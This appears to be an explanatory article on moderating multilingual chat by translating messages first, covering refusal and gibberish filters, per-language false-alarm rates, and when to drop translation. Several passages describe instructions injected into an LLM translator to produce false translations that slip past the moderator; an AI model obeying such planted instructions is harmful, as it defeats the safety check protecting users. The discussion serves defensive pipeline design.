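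The answer also has to be in a language the moderator can read. X-Guard, for example, translates answers that aren't in English. If the translator is an LLM, an answer that repeats the injected instruction could cause a second false translation, so a dedicated translation model is safer for this step.

Moderating answers also has practical drawbacks. The system has to generate an answer before rejecting it, and a chatbot that normally displays its answers word by word has to wait for the check to finish or risk showing part of a harmful answer. The check also comes too late if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

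### Holding messages that look wrong

A fail-closed pipeline passes a message only if it has a usable translation and a clear verdict, so it has to recognise refusals and gibberish.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes filters that remove refusals and gibberish from translations during training data preparation. The refusal filter compares each translation's embedding with those of 16 typical refusal phrases and rejects any translation with a similarity above 0.72. Refusals in various languages scored 0.85 to 0.95, while genuine translations scored 0.40 to 0.61. The gibberish filter rejects a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct, or if any pair of words appears at least four times.

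In live chat, these filters would sometimes flag legitimate messages. A user who asks for help replying to a colleague may paste in an email that politely declines a request, and a faithful translation would resemble a refusal by the translator. Song lyrics can fail the repetition test. Retranslating the message, as for other alarms, would resolve many of these cases without human review.

Neither filter would stop the dog food question, because it is fluent and isn't a refusal. The pipeline can stop it only if the two moderators disagree or a check finds that the translation doesn't match its source.

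Disagreements are least informative in the languages that most need protection. HaloGuard's developers had an LLM check whether translations of harmful text had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found to be accurate, and the developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A pipeline that blocked every message whose translation such a checker rejected would block nearly all messages in Amharic. If it sent those messages to human reviewers instead, it would need enough reviewers who read Amharic, and users would have to wait for their decisions.

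### Whether to keep translating

The strongest evidence for keeping translation is still Meta's comparison, in which translating first usually beat using classifiers that lacked matching training data. HaloGuard's results in Hindi and Thai show that some newer multilingual moderators still have the problem translation was meant to solve.

Translation also appears to preserve harmfulness fairly well when nobody is attacking the translator. Kumar and colleagues had people label English texts and their translations as harmful or safe. The majority labels agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement. However, the translations were from English into 16 languages that have reasonably good machine translation.

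The case for dropping translation is strongest in widely used languages. On RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard 4B's F1 score was only slightly lower in Arabic (88.4) than in English (92.1), and HaloGuard raised fewer false alarms in European languages than in English. In such languages, an LLM translator may improve accuracy little, and it gives attackers another way to attack the system. None of these comparisons included instructions aimed at a translator, so they don't measure translation's main security disadvantage.

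For less common languages, dropping translation can lead to more false alarms on honest users' messages. At HaloGuard 4B's measured rates, every 1,000 harmless messages would produce about 127 false alarms in European languages and 607 in Hindi. Adding HaloGuard as a second moderator that can block messages would add nearly all of those false alarms, and an accurate translation could not cancel them.

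Raising the threshold for Hindi would reduce false alarms but let more harm through, often harm aimed at Hindi speakers. Sabadin and colleagues warn that a low false-alarm rate can hide missed harm. Of the eleven languages they tested, the larger Qwen3Guard raised the fewest false alarms in Hindi written in Latin letters, but it also missed the most hatred there. A developer should measure both kinds of error in each language before deciding whether to translate it.

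A chatbot could use a multilingual moderator for German and, for Nepali, forward the moderated translation instead of the original. A platform that publishes Nepali posts can't replace them with translations. It could translate them for moderation with a dedicated model, let a multilingual moderator flag posts but not block them by itself, and pay people who read Nepali to settle disagreements.
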